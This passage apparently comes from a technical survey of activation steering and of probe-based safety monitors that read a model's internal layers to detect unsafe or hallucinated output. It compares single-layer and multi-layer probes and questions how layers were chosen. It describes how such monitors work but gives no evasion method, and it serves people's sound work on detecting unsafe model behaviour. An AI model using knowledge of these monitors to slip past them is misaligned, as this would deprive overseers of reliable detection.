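Steering raised the share of prompts with every instruction met from 73.5% to 78.8% on a standard instruction-following test, and slowed text generation by about 16%. The slowdown is this small because the method skips steering whenever the unsteered model's second choice is too unlikely to pass a probability check. This check protects the text from excessive steering, but it also blocks any change that is too unlikely under the unsteered model. The method is therefore better suited to reinforcing instructions the model already tends to follow than to suppressing behaviours it strongly tends towards.

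### Reading several layers at once

A monitor that reads several layers can combine information that becomes readable at different depths. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) compares versions of one monitor that read 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 layers of a frozen model. Going from one layer to three raised the AUROC for detecting unsafe responses only from 0.965 to 0.968, but raised it for detecting hallucinations from 0.775 to 0.796. With eight layers, the AUROC for hallucinations was 0.799. Each additional layer makes the monitor larger and slower and increases its memory use, so the developers settled on three.

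The single layer in this comparison appears to be the final one, since the report attributes the gain to information that the final layer captures less completely. One well-chosen middle layer might therefore provide some of the improvement without extra computation.

*ForeSight* (2026) reports a much larger gain. It predicts early on whether a model's answer will be harmful, using selected features from many layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reached an average F1 of 73.1 out of 100, compared with 60.9 for a probe on the last layer and 59.9 for the "best" single-layer probe. The best single layer cannot score below the last layer on the same test, so the researchers presumably picked it on other data. If so, this is another example of a layer choice that did not carry over to the test data.

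ForeSight also discards most of the features, so the extra layers account for only part of the 13-point gain. In a test on another model, selecting features instead of using the full activations raised the F1 from 80.0 to 86.7. A fair test of reading several layers would need a single-layer probe with the same feature selection. That probe's layer would also need to be chosen on data unlike the training set, since a poorly chosen layer exaggerates the benefit of combining layers.
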